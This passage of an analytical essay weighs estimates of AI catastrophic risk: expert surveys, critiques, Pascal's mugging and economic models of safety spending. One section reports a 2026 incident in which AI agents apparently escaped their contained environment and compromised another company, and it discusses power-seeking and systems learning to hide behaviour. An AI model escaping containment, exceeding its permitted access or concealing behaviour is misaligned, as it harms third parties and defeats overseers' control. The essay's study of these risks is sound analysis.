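Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070, like any estimate with a fixed date, combines c, the risk of catastrophe if highly capable AI arrives, with p, the chance that it arrives by that date. A low figure may therefore mean that the forecaster expects AI to be safe, or only that they expect it late. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and the chance of AGI by then at 50%, implies a risk of about 20% if AGI arrives by then.

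The best-known figures on catastrophic risk from AI come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how its staff ran the survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a question that assumed highly capable AI would arrive, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of a question that did not make that assumption.

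More recent answers come from an expert panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel to consider two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so answers for that scenario approximate the risk if highly capable AI arrives by 2030.

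Two smaller groups are useful for comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose typical participant resembled a junior AI professional. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people chosen because they disagreed.

| Respondents | Event | Condition or time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance |
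| Epoch AI's participants | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Human-level AI arrives | Three-quarters gave over 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| The same experts | The same event | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
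| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction | Within 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| Concerned experts among the 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics among the 22, mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |

The forecasts also differ in which events they count, as well as in their conditions. An AI that killed a tenth of humanity would count for the 2026 panel without being an extinction, while an AI that took over permanently without killing many people would not count at all. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three individual researchers' estimates of extinction, which are not comparable because their time limits and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no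 stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Critics have disputed the 2023 survey in particular. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that half the respondents considered everyday harms, such as misinformation, before any question mentioned extinction. Only 15% of those invited took part, but about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

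Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the most informative check, because it shows that committed campaigners cannot have produced the result. But it also makes the 5% look less like expertise, since people with hardly any view of the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Adding a 100-year limit barely changed the mean, so respondents either expect almost all the danger within a century or did not attend closely to the limit.

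Existential risk seems less prominent among researchers' worries when nobody asks them for a probability. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. When asked in an open question for the one thing that worried them most, 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. In response to a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

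These answers are compatible with the medians in the table. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Opinion may have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

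### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a forecast. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past event is similar enough to stand in for one. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, but nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare. Even if someone has forecast elections well, we cannot tell from that whether their 1% for extinction should have been 0.01%.

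*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also gives reasons to expect a low c. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to find uses for new methods and even slower to adopt them where mistakes could do serious harm. People would trust an AI with major roles only after it had performed well in minor ones, and they could keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. If this is right, the power-seeking argument fails mainly at the step where AI systems obtain power. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their survey as a sign that most AI researchers view AI similarly.

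AI Impacts concedes much to the first essay, advising readers to treat researchers' forecasts as rough estimates that need further analysis. It argues that these guesses still disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. It also argues that policymakers cannot avoid guessing, since any decision to rush or regulate a technology relies on a guess about how dangerous it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also accepts that no objective probability is available, but treats subjective ones as useful inputs.

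The point about unavoidable guesses is a good one, because if nobody can justify a 10% probability of catastrophe, nobody can justify 0.01% either, and a government that does nothing is relying on a low figure without stating it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about burdensome restrictions than about research. Restrictions limit what people may do, so a government should be able to defend the estimate behind them, whereas a research grant needs less justification. Whether a very small probability justifies even a grant is a separate question.

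The evidence on whether AI is a normal technology is mixed. AI has had little effect so far on economic output or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI companies use their own models in research long before most other organisations adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere does not limit how much power AI gains inside those companies. The expectation that people will wait for proof of reliability before giving AI more freedom also looks doubtful after 2026.

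### What the agent incidents of 2026 can show

In one incident that year, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios, OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development.

The incident is direct evidence that agents can fail to stay within limits, and that a leading developer gave them enough freedom to harm another company before the developer could rely on them. It bears on the third step of the power-seeking argument and, less clearly, on the second. An agent may break into a computer only because access helps with an assigned task, without any lasting desire for power. But defenders of instrumental convergence would point out that their thesis predicts systems will seek access as a means to something else.

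The incident does not show that an AI could keep power while people tried to take it back. OpenAI was still able to pause its own work. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger as saying both that "the risk from present models is low" and that AI could kill all humans if development continues. These statements are consistent because the second concerns systems that do not exist yet.

Such an incident should raise someone's estimate of the risk only to the extent that it was more likely if AI is on course for catastrophe than if it is not. Someone who gave catastrophe a 10% chance beforehand, and thinks the incident was twice as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe, should raise their estimate to about 18%. Someone who expected careless agents in either case should hardly change theirs. Visible failures may even lower the risk by prompting developers to fix the cause, provided the fix does not merely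 teach later systems to hide the same behaviour.

### Why conditional risk may depend on the date

The power-seeking argument applies to any arrival date, but c may depend on the date. In their written explanations to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

The panel's figures give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If conditional risk were 10% whenever AI arrived, the 2% median for the slow scenario would imply only a 20% chance that superhuman AI arrives between 2030 and 2100. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2047. If the chance of arrival by 2100 is at least 50%, a total risk of 2% implies a conditional risk of at most 4% for later arrival, less than half the figure for arrival by 2030. The true gap could be smaller, because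 the calculation combines medians from different groups and AI that arrives in 2090 has little time to cause a catastrophe before 2100.

One reason for the gap is that a late arrival leaves time for warnings. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave only a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If superhuman AI arrived in 2028, it would probably come before any of these smaller disasters.

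A fast takeoff would also shorten the time for preparation. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to AI above the human level, which would soon design something far more capable. His argument assumes that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (the proportionality thesis). David Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe this, since improvements may become harder to find. Bales and colleagues add that we may only be able to rank systems as more or less intelligent, not measure how much more, in which case "proportionate" would have no meaning. They still find the thesis less outlandish than it first seems, because it only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI far beyond human ability, and each step could take years.

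Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

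A fast takeoff could happen in 2028 or in 2060. An early one would be more dangerous than a late one only if the intervening years bring better safety research and institutions able to act on it. Delay could also increase the danger. If computing power becomes much cheaper before the first human-level AI appears, its developers could run far more copies at once, which is one of the routes to power that Bales and colleagues describe.

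If c does fall with time, then p and c are not independent, and a change in the timeline forecast changes the total risk. For example, the conditional risk might be 10% for arrival by 2030 and 4% for any later date, with AI certain to arrive eventually. Someone who gives arrival by 2030 a 20% chance would then put the total risk at 5.2%. If new evidence raises that chance to 60%, the total rises to 7.6%, even though the person has learned nothing new about how AI behaves.

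## Whether a small chance of catastrophe is enough to act on

The usual justification for research to prevent an unlikely AI catastrophe is expected value. A 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would justify a very large effort even though the disaster will probably not happen. The same arithmetic can justify acting on any chance, however small, if the possible loss is big enough, and critics see this as a reason to doubt the argument.

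### Pascal's mugging

The standard counterexample comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people that is too long to write out but takes only a few symbols to define. Yudkowsky worried that the size of a threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks, and he had no satisfactory answer.

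Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the problem as a dialogue with more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres and promises to repay him by magic the next day. The bargaining goes as follows:

1. Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day of life. He thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, without limit.
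2. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion.
3. At those odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days is worth one day in expectation, which is exactly the price of the wallet.
4. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days instead. This is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal would gain 99.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. Greater scepticism would not have protected him for long, because if he had thought the mugger a thousand times less likely to keep the promise, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as much.

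Pascal might have avoided the mugging by lowering his probability as fast as the promised reward grew. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* describes a general rule like this, under which anyone has roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance of having the power to affect 10ⁿ people. A mugger then gains nothing by raising the offer. But under the same rule, an AI researcher starts with only about a 1 in 8 billion chance of being able to affect everyone alive. Evidence can raise that figure, as it does for the leader of a nuclear-armed state, so the researcher's case would depend on how good the evidence is that they have such influence.

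In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will change it, rather than on magic. Some people defend AI safety research by claiming that the future is so vast that any chance of protecting it is worth the cost. They would have trouble explaining why they should not buy the pint, since the same reasoning applies to it.

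### Three different probabilities

Many defenders of the research answer that it cannot be a Pascal's mugging because catastrophe is not especially improbable. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at 5%. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a counterexample in April 2026. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all people to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for a wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but the chance that the stranger can affect the coin is negligible, so paying him would be as foolish as paying Bostrom's mugger.

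The debate tends to run together three probabilities:

- the probability that a catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more about it
- the probability that society could prevent it by making a serious effort
- the probability that one particular person's work prevents it

In Thornley's example, the risk of catastrophe is high, but the person in the alley has almost no chance of preventing it. Someone choosing a career needs to know how likely their own work is to prevent a catastrophe, and they can't infer that from a high risk alone.

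Unlike an individual, a government can pay for thousands of researchers, regulate the companies that build AI or try to slow them down, so it needs to know whether society as a whole could prevent the catastrophe. If the danger is large, it is fairly safe to assume that a government could reduce it substantially, because people are creating the danger and governments have power over them. Pointing to a high risk is therefore a reasonable answer to someone who says that public policy on AI is a Pascal's mugging, but not to an individual who has the same worry about their own efforts.

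Thornley thinks individuals have a good enough chance too, partly because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. That is a weak reason, because the same short chains connect a president to millions of other people, most of whom want something else. It is better to estimate what the whole field could achieve and then work out one person's share.

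### From the field's effect to one person's share

Suppose everyone will go to hell if a coin lands tails, and a million people could each lower the chance of tails by 1 in 2 million by giving up their wallet. Together they would eliminate the 50% risk. But if each refused because 1 in 2 million is too small to bother with, everyone would face a 50% chance of hell just to keep their wallets. It makes little sense to dismiss small contributions one at a time when they add up to a large reduction in risk.

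This reasoning does not justify paying the mugger. A million payments to him would all depend on the same claim, so the chance of success would stay at 1 in 10 quadrillion however many people paid. AI safety research lies somewhere between the two cases. Different projects can each remove part of the risk, but they could also fail together, for instance if no method available in time can control a superintelligence. A realistic estimate of the field's effect has to include that possibility.

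Here is a calculation with invented but moderate numbers:

1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% without further research.
2. A programme of 10,000 researchers would remove a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point.
3. One percentage point shared equally among 10,000 people is 1 in a million each.

The shares are unlikely to be equal. Suppose the field grows from 100 people to 10,000, and its success rises with the logarithm of its size, as Cotton-Barratt assumes. A person who joins when the field has N members then lowers the risk by about 0.01 ÷ (N × ln 100). That is about 1 in 46,000 for someone who joins near the beginning and about 1 in 4.6 million for the last to join.

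Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people should care about the far future even if they ignore very small probabilities. One of her reasons is that humanity collectively has a non-negligible chance of preventing extinction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of her paper, a conservative estimate is that $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 250 careers of 20 years, each of which would lower the risk by at least 1 in 25 million on average.

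Even 1 in 25 million is 400 million times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. Reducing the chance of extinction by that much would save 320 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, so it does not need an astronomical payoff to matter.

These figures assume that research only lowers the risk. Some of it may raise it, for example by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development, and people in the field disagree about which projects do this. A researcher with a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.6-in-a-million chance of causing one lowers the risk by only 0.4 in a million on net. If the two chances were equal, the size of the stakes would give no reason to do the work.

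### Everyday risks near one in a million

Societies already work hard to reduce risks of about this size, as Gregory Lewis (2022) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so airliners have more than one engine, and pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Yet engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and one pilot's preparation on one day lowers that risk only slightly. In civil engineering, building collapses and comparable disasters happen perhaps once per million structure-years or less. A single careful inspection makes little difference to that rate, but people praise inspectors, like pilots, for their diligence.

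Lewis concludes that worries about Pascal's mugging are misplaced for probabilities of one in a million or higher, but he allows that we may need a different approach at 1 in 10⁶⁰.

The size of a risk depends on how it is divided up. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being hurt, though the risk of each crossing might seem small enough to ignore. He therefore suggests a looser test, under which a probability isn't dismissed as too small if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. A researcher whose own chance is 1 in 25 million passes this test as part of a programme whose chance is 1 in 100,000.

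The comparison with seatbelts and airline safety has limits. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, while a research career takes decades that could go to other good causes. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a tiny reduction in the risk per flight prevents crashes, and engineers can check the failure rates against records.

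Asteroid defence, another of Lewis's examples, is closer to AI safety because one impact could end civilisation. He puts the chance of a collision that large at 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century, and astronomers have spent decades looking for dangerous objects. They also have a record of past impacts to work from, which AI researchers lack. Lewis's examples still show that a low probability alone is no reason to dismiss the work, but whether it is worth a career depends on what it requires and on the alternatives.

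### Ignoring very small probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities become extremely small. Following it everywhere leads to fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines this, roughly, as the view that for any guaranteed gain v and any probability ε above zero, some finite gain V is large enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Under expected value, if value has no upper limit, any V greater than v ÷ ε is large enough.

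The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a modern version in which people treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. He argues that people who don't do this will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and close to death.

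Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. The *Summary* of Kosonen's paper mentions two eighteenth-century proposals, Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768, and reports that Monton considers the choice "subjective within reason". A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would count under Condorcet's threshold but have no value under Buffon's.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how the risk is described. The wiki entry on Pascal's mugging notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. In a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, each has a one-in-a-million chance, so someone using Buffon's threshold would have to ignore them all, even if every prize were a fortune. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that people who discount small probabilities need a procedure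 for deciding which unlikely outcomes to keep, and that one kind of procedure leads back to the fanatical verdicts they wanted to avoid.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a better version, tail discounting, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. This solves the lottery problem. But creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is then no better than creating one with a probability just above it. Kosonen adds in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that people who follow tail discounting can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

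Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how valuable any outcome can be. A ceiling has odd results even at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery can make the second bet worse.

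"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" mainly argues that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities against large payoffs has to accept something hard to believe. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with 99.9% probability. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life but has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

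A theory is reckless if it implies that every swap is worth making, because anyone who follows it will give up a sure good for almost certain death. If it implies that even one swap is not worth making, it is timid, because they will turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

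Recklessness has other drawbacks. Given some weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. Reckless theories also imply that it is worth taking gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite although every prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore swap any prize they won in this game for another turn.

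Wilkinson accepts fanaticism even in an extreme case. A donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or to fund speculative physics research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson concedes that choosing the physics seems absurd, but argues that intuition is a poor guide to small probabilities. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Rejecting fanaticism also has strange consequences, such as making the best choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

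Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for such long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so some of their long shots will succeed. This reply works better for charity in general than for AI safety, where thousands of researchers are trying to prevent the same event.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but most of the case for AI safety research does not depend on it. A 5% risk of catastrophe is far above every threshold mentioned here, and so is a one-percentage-point reduction in that risk. The dispute matters more to individuals, whose chances of making a difference fall below Buffon's threshold in all the calculations above. It matters most to anyone who thinks catastrophe or its prevention is extremely unlikely and relies on the size of the future to justify acting anyway.

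### An argument from a 1% chance

How little does someone have to believe about AI to think the risk deserves attention? Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to make the requirements as weak as possible. In paraphrase, the argument is:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and there is at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
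2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI advances without sudden jumps, humans could gradually lose control of their future.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.
5. Therefore AI risk urgently warrants further investigation and precautions.

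Like other arguments from severity, this one needs a weak premise about timing as well as one about danger, and Chappell quantifies the timing premise. If superintelligence had no real chance of arriving for centuries, the argument would no longer support the word "urgently" in its conclusion.

The argument needs only a small chance that superintelligence will arrive soon. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of its arriving in the next century at only 10%, spread evenly, or 1% per decade. If its arrival would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe within the decade is 1 in 1,000, which is still a thousand times Lewis's threshold.

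One commenter on Chappell's essay argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, and that progress with today's language models is poor evidence because they lack abilities that general intelligence requires. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The commenter answered that early progress can mislead. Ada Lovelace could have been excited about Charles Babbage's designs in 1843, but the first general-purpose electronic computer took another century. This example shows that a long delay is possible, but Chappell's premise already allows up to a 99% chance of one. After the progress of 2026, it is hard to defend a figure below 1%.

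The commenter's other objection was that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist. This would be a problem even if the 1% figure were right, since none of Chappell's premises is about how much research could achieve. Chappell admitted not knowing enough about safety research to respond, and had aimed the argument only at people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. The argument is good enough for that purpose. Investigating a risk is one way to find out whether anyone can reduce it, so a modest first effort does not need proof that research works. A large programme would need better evidence of what the research can do.

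## How much spending the risk justifies

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. US agencies use figures of about $10 million.

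The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used this figure to work out what protection from AI is worth to people alive today:

1. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
2. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so $100,000 is more than a year's output.
3. If the danger arrives within 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time. It then comes to $5,000 a year, a little over 5% of GDP.

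The studies behind the $10 million figure mostly concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. At the same rate, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk would pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Few people could give up $100,000 as easily as $1,000, so most would probably pay somewhat less.

Jones compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mainly because people cut back their economic activity. Nobody arrived at the 4% by weighing costs against lives, and Jones sees little reason to think it was the right amount. This weakens the inference that avoiding a larger risk from AI would be worth at least as much. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues calculated that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, using an early mortality estimate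 of 0.44%.

### Jones's model

Willingness to pay leaves out whether the spending works. Jones adds this in a model of a typical person living through a dangerous period of T years. The person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise:

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y**

- u(c) is the benefit the person gets from consumption during the period.
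- δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, which falls as x rises.
- V is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β discounts it because it comes later.

The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar would cost as much in lost consumption as it would gain in safety:

**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V**

Jones rearranges this into a rule of thumb, where s is the share of income that goes to safety:

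**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, assumes a risk of 1%, and values a life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

The full model also has to describe how quickly spending lowers the risk. Jones's formula is equivalent to this one, where G is total safety spending measured in years of GDP:

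**Remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᴳ]**

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk without any spending | 1% | 0% to 2% | Severity arguments and expert surveys |
| T, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Forecasts of AI progress |
| φ, share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% | Guess |
| ξ, share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% | Guess |
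| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 | Studies of what people pay for safety |
| Discount factor | 0.99 a year | Fixed | Economic convention |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed | Ethical choice |

The 1% risk estimate covers a limited period, so it depends on timeline forecasts as well as severity. It is also well below the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Jones has no data for φ and ξ, which together represent tractability. The simulations use wide ranges because nobody knows how tractable the risk is.

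Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
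| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

With more time to prepare, people spend a smaller share of GDP each year but more in total. They spend about two years' GDP over 20 years, compared with less than one year's GDP over five. Quadrupling the period therefore cuts the yearly share by less than half, so forecasts affect the yearly budget less than one might expect.

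The best share to spend falls to 7.2% if spending achieves little, because there is less reason to do it. The share also falls, to 12.5%, if spending achieves a great deal, because a smaller sum then removes most of the removable risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges above. The average level of justified spending was 8.1% of GDP a year, and 65% of the simulations gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

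### Why the model's answers are too high

The baseline answer of 15.8% of GDP a year is inconsistent with a $10 million value of life. Over ten years, the baseline programme would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Only half of the 1% risk is removable, and even removing all of that half would be worth $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP a year over the decade.

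The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures safety spending as a share of the whole period's income, but the value of a life in multiples of one year's income. With a ten-year period, this makes the benefits ten times too large relative to the costs. Jones's opening calculation avoids the problem by dividing the $100,000 by the number of years.

In the baseline that Jones summarises in slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000, so people who accepted these numbers would not buy it.

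Once the units match, the best share is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, which also counts one future generation and has a best share of about 2.7%. The simulation results have the same mismatch, so they do not support the 1% recommendation either.

Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. Because the benefits were ten times too large, spending 15.8% of GDP is right for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%, the researchers' median estimate. With Jones's guesses about effectiveness, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

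At a 1% risk, some spending is also justified if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. If it would remove 99%, the top of Jones's range, the best amount to spend is about 2% of GDP. That assumption isn't outlandish, since a year of US GDP is about $29 trillion and could pay for almost any research programme anyone has proposed. But it is still a guess, and the justified spending ranges from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year depending on the guess.

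### Lashkari's objections

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questioned the effectiveness figure, putting two question marks over the 0.01 in Jones's rule of thumb. He praised Jones's paper as bold and transparent, and thought economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data.

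The Covid comparison seemed weaker to Lashkari. Covid killed identifiable people, and economists could measure what the response cost. The risk from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also suggested a comparison with climate change. Its probabilities are easier to predict and its disasters more concrete, yet the US spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on mitigation and prevention. Jones's larger figures would be unusual as public spending by that standard, though the US may be spending too little on climate change as well.

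Lashkari also doubted the survey evidence for the risk, because people tend to avoid probabilities near zero, overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and answer differently when the wording changes. These biases could make the 5% median too high. Jones assumes only 1%, so the median could be five times too high without affecting his baseline, but a corrected calculation has less room for such an error.

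A deeper objection is that Jones treats AI development as given in asking how much to spend on making it safer. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule that forbids a company to release a system until it passes certain tests costs little in research, but may cost a lot in delayed products. Similarly, most of the 4% of GDP in the Covid figure was activity that people gave up, and only a small part went to research. Even a sound estimate of what society should sacrifice would therefore not be a budget for AI safety research.

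Some of Lashkari's points could justify more spending. Extinction may be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also ends humanity. People may also dislike not knowing the odds, and so might plan for the worst plausible probability instead of the average one. He also noted that people learn about the danger as the technology spreads, while Jones's model has a single decision at the start. Learning could favour spending less at first, then more if the danger looks worse.

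### Cost-benefit analysis for governments

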